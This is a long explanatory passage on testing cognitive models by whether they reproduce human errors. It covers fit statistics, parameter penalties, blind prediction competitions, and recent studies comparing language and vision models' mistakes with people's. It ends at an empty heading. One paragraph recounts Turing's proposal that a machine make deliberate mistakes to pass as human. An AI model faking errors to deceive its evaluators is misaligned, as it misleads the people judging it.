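A claim about mechanism is easier to test when it predicts how errors will change in a new situation. Da Pelo and colleagues cite evidence that people plan less in the two-step task, and rely more on the model-free strategy, when something else occupies their working memory. A model with a human memory limit should make the same shift. Centaur has access to the whole transcript at any point, so nothing in its design forces this shift, although it could have learned the pattern if its training data included people doing two tasks at once.

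Researchers could therefore give people and models a second task that is not in Centaur's training data, and make it gradually harder. If Centaur kept planning after people stopped, that would be evidence against a shared mechanism, even though its choices in the ordinary game look human.

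## Can a wrong model reproduce human errors?

A model can reproduce human errors and still be wrong about the mind, especially if it is flexible. Suppose people get 10%, 20% and 40% of answers wrong in an easy, a medium and a hard condition. A curve with three free parameters (numbers the researcher adjusts to fit the data) can pass exactly through those points. It could also have passed through 40%, 10% and 20%, so the perfect match is no evidence for the theory behind the curve.

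This matters more to a psychologist who treats errors as clues to mechanism than to someone who only wants predictions. The psychologist therefore needs to know what other results the model could have matched.

### What a good fit leaves out

By 2000, psychologists had spent half a century supporting theories by showing that they fit data closely. That year, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler argued that readers learn almost nothing from a good fit alone. They said readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fit, how precise the data are, and whether any other result was plausible.

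Suppose a theory implies that doubling the length of a list raises the error rate by 5 to 10 percentage points, whatever its parameter values. An experiment finds a rise of 8 points. If that figure is accurate to within a point, the theory has passed a real test, because a rise of 20 points would have refuted it. If the figure could be off by 20 points either way, hardly any result would have refuted the theory. And if every serious theory predicts a rise of 5 to 10 points, even a precise result gives no reason to prefer one over another.

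A rival theory that allows anything from a 50-point fall to a 50-point rise also fits the 8-point rise. But if each theory treats all the values in its range as equally likely, the probability of a result between 7 and 9 points is 40% under the narrow theory and 2% under the broad one. The result therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow theory by 20.

Roberts and Pashler also said that no theory supported mainly by good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress. Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe replied in 2002 that developing a theory should begin, but not end, with good fits, and gave counterexamples including Kepler and Mendel. Roberts and Pashler answered that a fit is meaningful only if the theory could plausibly have failed to fit. Kepler's laws easily meet that condition, since they rule out nearly every path a planet might take.

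The two sides disagreed only slightly, because both wanted researchers to do more than show a good fit. Roberts and Pashler's argument applies most strongly to papers that report only how closely a model fits. It applies less to a theory like the subtraction bugs, where a single different digit would clearly have counted against the diagnosis.

Danielle Navarro argued in 2019 that researchers often learn more from seeing how a qualitative pattern emerges from a model than from scoring the model's performance. This is a good reason to look beyond the score, but a matching pattern is weak evidence if different settings of the model would have produced the opposite pattern. Roberts wrote in Science 2.0's *Thorstein Veblen and experimental psychology* that the practice he and Pashler had criticised "was common (and continues)".

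### Charging for parameters

The usual remedy is to penalize a model for each free parameter. Suppose two models predict the same 500 two-way choices. We can compare their fit by log-likelihood, where values closer to zero are better and a coin toss would get −347.

| | 2 parameters | 6 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −310 | −304 |
| BIC | 632 | 645 |
| AIC | 624 | 620 |

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters, n the number of choices and ln L the log-likelihood. Lower is better. With 500 choices, each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about 3.1 to avoid raising the BIC. Four extra parameters would need to raise it by 12.4, but here they raise it by only 6, so the model without them has the better BIC even though it fits worse.

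The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2k − 2 ln L. Each parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by only 1, so AIC favours the larger model. AIC estimates how well a model will predict new data of the same kind, while BIC approximates how probable the data are under the model, averaged over its possible parameter values. A researcher who calculates both and reports only the more convenient one can make a preferred model look better supported than it is.

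AIC and BIC compare models but don't test whether any of them is good. Stocco and colleagues compare two ACT-R models of a volunteer who guessed 64 times whether a hidden number was above or below 5. The three-parameter model had a log-likelihood of −43.32 and the two-parameter model had −45.88. Both criteria favour the larger model, and the researchers conclude that it fits better even allowing for its complexity.

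But a coin toss has a log-likelihood of −44.36 on 64 guesses and no parameters, so its AIC and BIC are both 88.7. The larger model has an AIC of 92.6 and a BIC of 99.1. By both criteria, a coin toss describes this volunteer better than either model. Stocco and colleagues did compare the smaller model with chance for a second volunteer, whose guesses it predicted much better than a coin toss.

### Flexibility that a count misses

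Some parameters affect a model's predictions far more than others. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes AUTOCOG, a system that writes theories as programs and tests them against human choices. In one study, people chose between options using cues of known reliability. The winning theory weighted each cue by its reliability raised to a power that could differ from person to person.

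Suppose the model weights each cue by its reliability raised to an exponent, and three cues have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The best cue favours option A and the other two favour option B. With an exponent of 0, every cue has a weight of 1, and B wins by 2 to 1. With an exponent of 1, B wins by 1.5 to 0.9. With an exponent of 10, A wins by 0.35 to 0.14. Changing the exponent therefore lets the model match the choices of people who count cues, people who weigh them and people who follow only the best one. Psychologists had treated these as three rival strategies.

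BIC penalizes this exponent as much as a parameter that only raises or lowers the overall error rate. The theory still rules out any cue outweighing a more reliable one, unless the exponent is negative. It unifies three strategies, rather than just fitting all of them, only if a person's exponent stays the same from one set of problems to the next.

Minimum description length, or MDL, tries to measure flexibility directly. It treats a model as a way of compressing the data, and charges for the length of the compressed version:

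MDL = −ln L + (k/2) ln(n/2π) + a term for the form of the equation

The last term is larger when changing the parameters produces many clearly different patterns of data. For the models of 500 choices, the other terms add up to 314.4 with two parameters and 317.1 with six. The two-parameter model is ahead by only 2.8, so it would lose if its equation were flexible enough.

One simulation tested whether two model selection methods, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and minimum description length (MDL), could identify which forgetting curve had generated artificial data. Two of the curves had the same number of parameters but combined them differently. When the data came from one of these curves, AIC identified it 70% of the time and MDL 92%. For the other, AIC was right 97% of the time and MDL 92%. However, MDL requires an equation for the probability of every response, and many cognitive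 architectures are too complicated to derive one from.

### New people and new conditions

Researchers can do without penalties by testing a model on data not used to fit it. Suppose the two models, with their parameters unchanged, predict 500 choices by new people, and the smaller model gets a log-likelihood of −313 while the larger gets −325. The larger model did better on the original choices but worse on the new ones because it overfitted, meaning that its extra parameters captured chance patterns in the first sample.

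Researchers should test a model on choices by different people from those whose choices they used to fit it. If they test it on other choices by the same people, the model can do well by learning those people's personal habits. Even with new people, a wrong model can match human errors by accident, because the new people do the same task with the same materials.

Jerome Busemeyer and Yi-Min Wang proposed a harder test in 2000. The researcher fits each model in one set of conditions, keeps its parameters fixed, and predicts behaviour in new conditions where the models' predictions differ. Suppose people remember 80% of a list after one hour and 64% after two. Two models fit these figures perfectly. In the first, people lose a fifth of what they still remember every hour, and in the second, they lose a fifth each time the delay doubles. The first model predicts that they will remember about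 0.5% of the list after 24 hours, and the second predicts about 29%.

A single measurement the next day would separate these models, although no penalty could have done so on the original data. Changing Centaur's instructions was an imperfect test of the same general kind.

### A competition to predict choices

A competition can stop researchers from adjusting their models after seeing the answers. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues announced one in *2018 Choice Prediction Competition (CPC18)*. It had one contest for predicting how a population would choose in unfamiliar problems and another for predicting how individuals would choose. Volunteers had chosen between pairs of gambles for real money. They faced each pair 25 times and started seeing the results only after the first five choices.

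Entrants received *Calibration Data for Choice Prediction Competition 2018 (CPC18)*, a set of 510,750 choices, to build their models. The complete set, published later as *All raw data for CPC18*, contains 694,500 choices, so the organisers had held back 183,750 for the test.

Reichman, Griffiths and colleagues report in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* that BEAST-GB won. It builds on BEAST, a psychological theory in which people compare the average payoffs of the gambles and also imagine a few outcomes, sometimes with a bias such as expecting the worst. A machine-learning method then combines BEAST's prediction with other features of the gambles, using many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones.

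On two other large data sets, BEAST-GB predicted choices better than neural networks and dozens of existing behavioural models. Those comparisons are less independent than the competition, because the organisers had promised the winners co-authorship of the paper. Some of the organisers had also helped to develop BEAST.

The result is good evidence that BEAST captures something about how people choose, because adding it gave better predictions than learning from data alone. The combined model also adds up decision trees, but its success doesn't show that people choose that way. A model can therefore pass a blind test on new problems even when part of its mechanism is plainly unlike a person's.

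The ranking also depends on which problems are used. Lisheng He, Pantelis Analytis and Sudeep Bhatia compared 58 published models of risky choice on another large collection of data. A version of prospect theory predicted individuals' choices best, both for gambles with only gains and for those that mixed gains and losses. Prospect theory had done less well in the 2018 competition and an earlier one. One likely reason is that many of the competition's choices came after feedback, which prospect theory doesn't cover.

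### Do shared mechanisms protect an architecture?

People who work with cognitive architectures have another answer to Roberts and Pashler. They require the same mechanisms and parameter values to serve many tasks. Suppose ten experiments each produce 500 choices. Ten separate models with four parameters each have 40 parameters in total, while an architecture that uses the same four values for every experiment has four. By BIC, the 36 extra parameters would be worthwhile only if they raised the total log-likelihood by more than 153.

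Critics object that ACT-R has too many adjustable parameters to constrain modellers. Lebiere and colleagues reply that modellers use default values supported by earlier research, replace parameters with automatic mechanisms where they can, and build models using shared methods. These practices help only if modellers follow them.

Parameter values can also depend on which results the researcher fits. Stocco and colleagues estimated how fast the model's memories should fade for the volunteer whose guesses were no better than coin tosses. The best decay rate was 0.47, close to ACT-R's default of 0.5, when they fitted how often the volunteer repeated a choice overall. It fell to 0.12 for the same volunteer, task and architecture when they fitted repeats after wins and after losses separately.

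Modellers have even more freedom when they write the knowledge a task requires. An ACT-R model of mental arithmetic is not supposed to use the computer's own ability to add, which rules out many unrealistic models. But the modeller can still have it recall the sum, count up from the larger number, adjust the answer to a similar sum or work column by column, and each method produces different errors.

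Kieras and Meyer (2026), in *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, acknowledge this freedom, describing the choice of strategy as "a qualitative and symbolic parameter". They work with EPIC, an architecture with detailed models of the eyes and hands. They limit this choice by starting from the fastest reasonable way to do the task, but they needed variations on that strategy to fit some of the data.

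The ACT-R model of intelligence analysts shows how much one such choice can matter. The model estimated the centre of each group's activity by averaging remembered events, which gave recent events too much weight. The modellers countered this by having it average its earlier estimates as well, which anchored it to its early judgements. Lebiere and colleagues write that this process involves no additional degrees of freedom. The second averaging adds no numerical parameter, but without it the model would have erred towards recent events instead.

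The modellers made a similar choice for probability matching. They let the model store, after each trial, what would have happened if it had matched the probabilities exactly, which is partly why matching was among the options it could remember.

Under MDL, the penalty for picking the best of N equally plausible programs is roughly ln N in log-likelihood. For 100 programs this is 4.6, close to the BIC penalty of 4.3 for one parameter when there are 5,000 choices in the data. Trying 100 sets of rules for a task and keeping the best therefore gives the model about as much freedom as adding one parameter for that task. The architecture in the example would still be much more constrained than ten separate models, but less so than its four shared parameters suggest.

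The freedom to write rules for each task can also protect an architecture from failure. Robinson, Williams and colleagues, in *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, imagine using a game to test the theory that coffee makes people alert, but people play the game worse when they are jittery. If coffee lowers their scores, most people would blame the game rather than the theory. Similarly, when a model built in the ACT-R architecture makes the wrong errors, its builders can blame the rules they wrote for the task rather than ACT-R. This is often reasonable, but if they do it every time, no experiment can count against the architecture.

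Researchers who test language models can choose how to word the prompt. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) used 30 variations of the prompts for five cognitive tasks, and found that changing only the wording could reverse which of two models did better. Researchers who pick the wording after seeing which one gives the most humanlike results are fitting a parameter, even if they don't change the model.

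### Errors a mechanism produces and errors added on top

In 1950, Alan Turing described the simplest way to fake human errors. A judge in the test now named after him could spot a machine because it was too good at arithmetic, so Turing proposed that the machine make deliberate mistakes.

Turing's paper includes a sample exchange in which someone takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621 instead of 105,721. A person would get that answer by forgetting to carry from the tens to the hundreds, though Turing doesn't comment on the mistake.

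A program could produce humanlike mistakes in addition by calculating the right answer and then altering a digit. Suppose people get 2% of sums wrong when there is nothing to carry and 12% wrong when there are three carries. A program that alters 7% of its answers at random would match the average over equal numbers of both kinds of sum, but it would make as many errors on the easy ones as on the hard ones. Its programmer could add rules for carries, tiredness and distraction one at a time, but each rule would fix one mismatch without predicting the next.

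An addition program that stores the carry in an unreliable memory would make more errors on sums with more carries. Its wrong answers would tend to be too low by 10, 100 or another power of ten, and it should make more errors if it had to remember a phone number while adding. One assumption leads to all these predictions, so the errors are much better evidence for it than if each prediction needed its own assumption.

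Most real models contain both kinds of error. Kieras and Meyer used EPIC to model people searching a display for a red bar among green ones, a red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical ones, or a digital 2 among 5s. In EPIC, an object is harder to make out when it is small or far from where the eyes are pointing. At their typical settings, a bar's colour has a 99% chance of being visible from 10 degrees away and its orientation a 69% chance, while a digit's shape is almost never visible at that distance. Objects that are close together can also swap features, so a target may look like one of its neighbours.

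EPIC also presses the wrong key at a constant rate. People reported a target that wasn't there on 1.4% of trials in each of the three tasks, so adding these slips at about that rate would reproduce the false alarms almost automatically. Missed targets are a better test because they rose from 2.5% for colour to 4.5% for shape. If slips also account for 1.4 percentage points of the misses, they explain more than half of the misses for colour but less than a third for shape.

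The remaining misses could come from swapped features or from giving up the search too soon. The modeller can build early quitting into the strategy too. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the same number of objects either spread evenly or in tight clusters. Clusters should cause many more swaps, but there is less reason to expect them to make people give up sooner.

Kieras and Meyer used the same search data to estimate how visible each feature was, because few independent measurements existed. But they required the estimates to be plausible, with colour easier to see than shape. Measuring each volunteer's side vision in a separate test would make the model's errors more convincing.

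The two kinds of error differ only in degree. ACT-R's designers added the noise in its memory too, and modellers can adjust that noise to match an error rate. Matching the kinds of wrong answers people give is therefore more impressive than matching how many they give.

### Quirks of the human data

A model can also go wrong by fitting the human data too closely. The search experiment had only nine or ten volunteers in each task, each of whom completed 4,000 trials. The averages are therefore precise, but they describe a few highly practised people. Kieras and Meyer chose the data for its quality, and also fitted the model to subgroups of volunteers who seemed to see and search in similar ways. Someone doing the task for the first time might use another strategy and make different errors.

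The people a model is compared with may also be a narrow sample. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues reported that people in some societies were much less susceptible to it than Americans. Researchers still dispute those differences, but a vision model that exactly matches American students may be reproducing a level of susceptibility that is not universal.

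A model can also fit the average without fitting any individual. Suppose half the volunteers always get only one kind of question wrong, and the other half always get only another kind wrong. The average error rate is 50% on both kinds, and a model that guesses on every question fits it perfectly. Stocco and colleagues describe a real case with three ACT-R models of how people parse sentences. One model fitted the group average best, but another consistently fitted individuals better, and the first model's apparent success was an artefact of averaging.

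Careless slips are a particular problem when models are scored by likelihood. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.999 and the person hits the wrong key, that single response adds 6.9 to the negative log-likelihood, about as much as predicting ten fair coin tosses would. Assuming that 2% of responses are random reduces this to about 4.5. But a modeller who can raise the rate of random responses freely can attribute any error the model fails to predict to carelessness.

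Slow responses can distort an average in the same way. In an example from Stocco and colleagues, one very long pause raised a volunteer's average response time from 10.9 to 18.4 seconds. They recommend keeping such trials and using likelihood, which gives them a low probability, instead of excluding them with an arbitrary cut-off. This works only if the model allows for occasional long pauses.

The way researchers choose questions can also create an apparent bias, as in the dispute over overconfidence, and some effects may not exist. According to *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* (2022), large replication projects have confirmed only about half of psychological findings. If a modeller picked ten findings at random and about five were false, a model that reproduced all ten would be worse than one that reproduced only the true ones. Modellers usually choose well-established effects,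 so probably fewer than half of the effects they use are false.

In one doubtful effect from the Stroop task, people respond faster to a neutral string of letters than to a colour word printed in the colour it names, although the match should help. Sohrabi and West (2025), in *The Fragility of the Reverse Facilitation Effect in the Stroop Task*, note that several models reproduce this effect even though other researchers have not consistently replicated it.

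Their own model attributes both the effect and its fragility to attention. Meaningful words take attention away from the colour, and neutral strings take less. A model that can produce either the effect or its absence risks fitting any result. To be convincing, it should predict in advance which neutral strings will produce the effect.

### A procedure for testing a model

Take a model in which people make mistakes in mental addition because they forget to carry. Its builder could guard against these problems as follows:

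1. Repeat the human experiment with new volunteers from several backgrounds, and drop any effect that doesn't reappear.
2. Include some sums that nobody could get wrong through poor arithmetic, such as 1 + 1. Use the errors on these to set the rate of careless slips, and don't adjust it later.
3. Write the model's rules from the volunteers' instructions before looking at their errors, and ask a second modeller to do the same independently. If the two versions make different errors, the architecture alone does not predict either pattern.
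4. Run the model across the full range of its parameters and list the error patterns it cannot produce. If some settings make errors rarer when there are more carries, finding the opposite in people is weak support.
5. Fit each volunteer separately, and compare the model with a coin toss and with simpler models, using a criterion chosen beforehand.
6. Freeze the rules and parameters, and publish predictions for new volunteers and for a new condition, such as adding while remembering a list of words. Only then collect the data.
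7. Switch off the careless slips and any other added errors, and check whether the wrong answers are still too low by 10 or 100 as often as people's are. If they aren't, forgotten carries were not what produced the match.

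## Do more capable systems make more human-like mistakes?

As language models become more capable, they could make more of the mistakes people make, or fewer. They learn from text that people wrote, including bad arguments and wrong sums, so they might pick up human-like mistakes without developers aiming for that. The most capable model would then also be the best model of a person, and testing errors separately would add little. But models also make fewer mistakes as they improve, including the ones people make.

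### Recognising altered pictures

In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks that are better at recognising photographs share more of people's errors. They used 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 pictures that gave one object the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. Sixteen standard networks classified the same pictures.

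On the mixed pictures, as on the line drawings, people and networks shared hardly more errors than expected by chance (κ was close to 0), although people agreed with one another much more. Networks that did better on ordinary photographs were no closer to people on the line drawings. Even CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system, behaved much like an ordinary one.

These networks were still much less accurate than people, averaging 54% on the silhouettes against 75% for people. A network that fails on so many easy pictures will make many errors that people don't, so the study couldn't show what would happen once networks were as accurate as people.

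Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) report in *LAION-C* that a 2021 follow-up found the gap in errors narrowing. They then checked whether newer models had narrowed it further. They tested 58 models and 19 students on pictures distorted in six ways, each at five strengths. For example, they covered pictures with stickers or rebuilt them as mosaics of other pictures.

The models had caught up with people in accuracy. The best model averaged 67.5%, compared with 47.0% for the average student and 55.2% when the best student was picked for each distortion. But κ between models and people was only about 0.15 to 0.45, similar to the range for older models on other pictures. The paper's main text gives the range as 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that the models became more accurate without becoming more human-like.

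They suspect that the models use clues people ignore. At the strongest setting, stickers covered about 92% of the object, yet some models could still name it, probably from the bits of background still visible. A model that recognises a boat from a patch of water will correctly label pictures that most people get wrong.

The range of κ is hard to interpret, however. Each student saw different pictures, so there was only one human answer per picture and no way to calculate the human ceiling. Li and colleagues also combined mild and extreme distortions in one score. Suppose two observers are each right on 90% of mildly distorted pictures and 30% of badly distorted ones, with equal numbers of both. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, κ is about 0.38, because both fail more often on the badly distorted pictures. This could explain most of the agreement they found.

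### Silhouettes with a human ceiling

Athreya and Malladi avoided the first problem by reusing 80 silhouettes from the 2020 study, for which the human ceiling is 0.489. They studied Gestalt grouping, the way people organise parts into wholes.

Of the 45 models they tested, 34 were more accurate than people, but only four of those reached the ceiling. These are the four, with some others for comparison:

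| | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| BEiT | 36.2% | 0.172 |

Across all 45 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and κ was 0.38, so more accurate models tended to share more of people's errors. But that tendency comes from the weaker models. Among the 34 that were more accurate than people, the paper's figures give a correlation of only about 0.05. Reaching human accuracy seems to help a model fail where people fail, but further gains in accuracy make no consistent difference.

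Newer versions of a model weren't reliably closer to people either. Claude Opus's score rose from 0.431 in version 4.5 to 0.589 in 4.6, then fell to 0.329 in 4.7. With only 80 silhouettes, some of this variation is probably chance.

A model that resembles people on one task may not do so on another. Claude Opus 4.6 was the closest to people on silhouettes. But when it had to pick the odd one out of three photographed objects, it agreed with people's usual choice only 40% of the time, compared with 39% for a model that always picked the same position. Across the study's four tasks, rank correlations between models' scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

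### Fallacies in logic

In *Humans in Humans Out* (2023), Philipp Koralus and Vincent Wang-Maścianica of Oxford looked for human-like errors in logic using the erotetic theory of reasoning, named after the Greek word for questioning. Under this theory, people treat a list of possibilities as a question and the next thing they learn as the answer, a habit that produces both sound reasoning and fallacies.

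For example, suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? About 60% of people say yes. According to the theory, they treat the first statement as a question about which of two situations they are in, and Sally's king as the answer. But Sally could also have a king in the second situation, so it doesn't follow that Mary has an ace. People can avoid the mistake by asking further questions, which lead them to consider the second situation again.

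Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy. They turned the problems into stories, for example about an alchemist's substances, and asked 38 language models what followed, if anything. For each model, they calculated the share of its wrong answers that matched the predicted fallacy.

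This share rose with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The rank correlation was 0.36 (p = 0.03) with the rating and 0.49 with estimated training compute, though compute estimates were available for only 19 models.

The finding is only that when a higher-rated model was wrong, it was somewhat more likely to be wrong in the predicted way. On average, models were right 41% of the time on these problems, and the correlation between rating and accuracy was almost exactly zero. The number of fallacies didn't reliably rise with rating either.

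The order of the statements affected the models' answers, as it does people's. Someone who hears about Sally's king first doesn't yet have a question for it to answer, so the theory predicts fewer fallacies. Reversing the order significantly reduced fallacies in 27 of the 38 models.

The study's main weakness is that nobody gave the 383 problems to people. Richardson and colleagues call an error human-like if the theory predicts it, so the trend is evidence about people only if the theory is right about these problems too. They also can't tell why the share of human-like errors rose. Stronger models may have learned from more examples of people's fallacious reasoning, or training on human feedback may have made models reason more alike.

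### Everyday reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short stories and asked them to choose between two completions. In one story, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. Both people and models often chose warmer, even though the soup was not on the stove.

People were right 71% of the time. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model that was right 61% of the time, best matched their successes and failures. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.89 across the different types of story. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were right 90% and 87% of the time, but they matched people less well because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

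This is compatible with the trend in fallacies because the models in the two studies differed in accuracy. The models that Richardson and colleagues tested got most of the logic problems wrong, so many of their answers could be human errors. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were already more accurate than people on the everyday stories, so further improvement meant avoiding errors that people make.

In a second group of 70 people, those who missed a question were much more likely to miss it again when they saw it later, so the human errors were not just slips. But some of the errors may be reasonable readings of the story. When there was coffee on the table, 79% of people said it would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would mention the stove unless the stew was on it. If so, a model that takes the story literally would score higher without reasoning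 any better.

Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the models for the source of the match. They found components that responded to details such as whether the story mentioned a painting or a mountain, and others that responded to relations such as north and south. Disabling the first kind reduced the match with people much more than disabling the second. This is good evidence that the models' human-like answers depend on the details of the story, but weaker evidence about people, since nobody could do the same experiment on them.

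### Rebuilding the rule behind a wrong answer

These studies count errors or compare them with a list of predictions. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to work out the rule behind each wrong answer. They used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and every other shape blue.

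People fill in the answer grid cell by cell, so they can make almost any mistake. The researchers started with answers from more than 1,700 people. They removed blank grids, copies of the grids in the question, and answers with only one or two wrong cells, which were probably misclicks. This left 7,402 wrong attempts at 723 puzzles.

For each different wrong answer, they followed these steps:

1. Take a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. People had written programs for half of the puzzles, and a language model wrote most of the rest.
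2. Give a language model the puzzle, the correct program and the wrong answer. Ask it to change a few lines so that the program produces the wrong answer.
3. Apply the changes, and delete any lines that no longer affect the result.
4. Run the new program, and keep it only if it produces the person's answer. On larger grids, one or two cells may differ.

They made 15 attempts per answer, allowing changes to two, four or eight lines. The method resembles BUGGY, the program that diagnosed children's subtraction errors by altering the correct procedure, but nobody has to write a catalogue of possible faults. The language model only suggests programs, and running them shows whether they work.

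The resulting programs reproduced 49.1% of the wrong attempts. For the puzzles with human-written programs, they reproduced 52.5%, while trying every possible change to a single line reproduced only 25.8%. Many human errors are therefore a few steps away from the right rule, but a person could have reached the same wrong grid in another way, and the method found a median of two programs for each wrong answer it could reproduce.

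LeGris and colleagues then looked at what the programs had in common. In the puzzle with the red shape, many people coloured the rightmost shape red. That rule is simpler than finding the least common shape, and it works for the first two examples but fails on the third. This was an example of the most common kind of error, in which people had the right operation but applied it using the wrong colour, size, position or other feature. It occurred in about 45% of the attempts that the researchers could classify by program. In another 12%, people left out steps.

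The programs behind human errors were also shorter than the correct ones, by 19.1% on average for the puzzles with human-written programs. The method tends to produce short programs because it can replace or delete lines but not add them. However, when the researchers ran it on correct answers as a control, the programs were only 5.2% shorter.

This control probably doesn't remove all the bias. A program that gives the correct answer needs no changes, while reproducing a wrong answer always requires at least one, and any change can make other lines useless. It would be fairer to make random changes to correct programs and then run the method on the wrong answers they produce. Errors that made a rule more complicated would also tend to be among the half that the method couldn't reproduce.

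About 21% of the reproduced attempts fitted some but not all of the examples. Of these, among the puzzles with human-written programs, 41% fitted the first example or first few, and only 17% fitted the last. People may check the examples in order and stop once a rule seems good enough. But puzzle designers may also put simpler examples first, so a rule that ignores a later complication would still fit the early ones.

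Another 1.7% fitted every example, so whether they were errors is debatable. The remaining 77% or so fitted none. If those programs describe what people were thinking, people often gave answers based on rules that had failed on every example they had seen. It seems at least as likely that many of them had a better rule in mind and applied it badly, or that the program reached the same answer in a different way.

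### The same method applied to models

LeGris and colleagues used the same method on two language models whose weights anyone can download. They ran one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it writes before answering. People solved about 60% of the puzzles on one attempt.

| | Puzzles solved | Errors reproduced | Extra shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9% |
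| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3% |

The last column compares programs for wrong answers with programs for correct ones. It shows that the models oversimplified too, and the less accurate ones did so more. Using the wrong feature was also the models' most common kind of error. It accounted for 43% of GPT-OSS-120B's errors at low effort and 62% at high effort, and for 64% of Qwen's.

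The researchers also trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by the operations in the programs. Each classifier's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen machine error as more machine-like than a human error on the same puzzle, with 0.5 as chance. Scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.77 for the less accurate versions of GPT-OSS-120B. For Qwen and the high-effort version, both more accurate than people, scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.63 and were not reliably better than chance.

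The more capable models made errors that were harder to distinguish from people's. Their programs were still more likely to contain added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, while people more often skipped a single step of drawing or colouring. The more accurate models also made fewer errors, which may have made those errors harder to classify.

But the models didn't fail on the same puzzles as people. Across 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rates and each model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, while the correlations among the models, including the different versions of GPT-OSS-120B, were 0.49 to 0.82. The other comparisons don't show this difference because they use only the 56 puzzles on which people and every version of the models made at least one mistake.

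### Thirteen tasks from the psychology laboratory

Hou and colleagues tested a much wider range of models, from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. The 13 tasks in their CogBattery cover working memory, control of attention, memory for events, understanding of other people and confidence.

Larger models generally did better. The main pattern in the models' scores correlated at about 0.80 with the logarithm of their size. But on seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70% of the models were further from the average person than is typical of people themselves (over one standard deviation), and larger models were not consistently closer. This table shows the gap on six tasks, for all the models and for the nine largest that answered without a separate reasoning stage:

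| Measure | People | All 54 models | Nine largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward minus backward accuracy on digit lists | 4.7 points | +37.2 | +15.1 |
| False alarms on ordinary letters in the 2-back task | 7.1% | +25.7 | +35.1 |
| Extra errors caused by conflict in the Stroop task | 5.1 points | +32.0 | +4.3 |
| Extra errors caused by conflicting arrows | 5.9 points | +6.5 | +10.0 |
| False alarms in the go/no-go task | 21.4% | +4.0 | −21.4 |
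| Accuracy on stories about false beliefs | 98.3% | −21.0 | −7.8 |

The last two columns give the difference from people in percentage points. Some of these differences are very uncertain because there are only nine large models. On the 2-back task, for example, the 95% interval runs from 10 to 64 points.

The larger models came close to people in the Stroop task, but made fewer mistakes than people in the go/no-go task, which involves pressing a key for one colour and doing nothing for another. People press when they shouldn't about a fifth of the time, while none of the nine largest models ever did. People make this mistake partly because they have to respond quickly, and the text version has no time limit.

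The 2-back task shows the opposite problem. People reported a match 37 percentage points more often for real matches than for lures, which repeat a recent letter from the wrong position. The difference was only 5 points for the models. The earlier letters remained in the models' input, so limited memory can't be the main reason. Many models seem not to have followed the instructions, and 16 of them gave nearly the same answer every time.

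Only the three models with a separate reasoning stage distinguished matches from lures better than people. More capable models might therefore stop making these errors altogether without ever making about as many as people do. The study can't show whether this is true, because it included no closed models.

### What people and models find hard

*Humanity's First Exam* includes the newest models. On its simple questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on vision. Kelly and colleagues found the same reversal across 19 narrower categories, where human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but the models almost always got it right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest for people and the hardest for the models.

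The way the researchers chose questions may exaggerate this reversal. But the five models used in selecting the questions showed the same order on the full set that people answered, so the reversal doesn't arise only from scoring people and models on different sets.

On the final benchmark, the models correctly answered 89% of the questions that all four people had solved and 93% of those that only three had. Questions that were easier for people were therefore no easier for the models. This is a weak test, because the researchers had already dropped every question that two or more people missed.

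People gave 248 wrong answers to the original 315 questions, and a reviewer attributed 244 of them to the person rather than to a flawed question. One question was about an event that never happened, and three of four people answered with the name of a real treaty. The models made similar mistakes. In about 8% of their wrong answers, they accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle without noticing a change.

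### The same kinds of mistake on different problems

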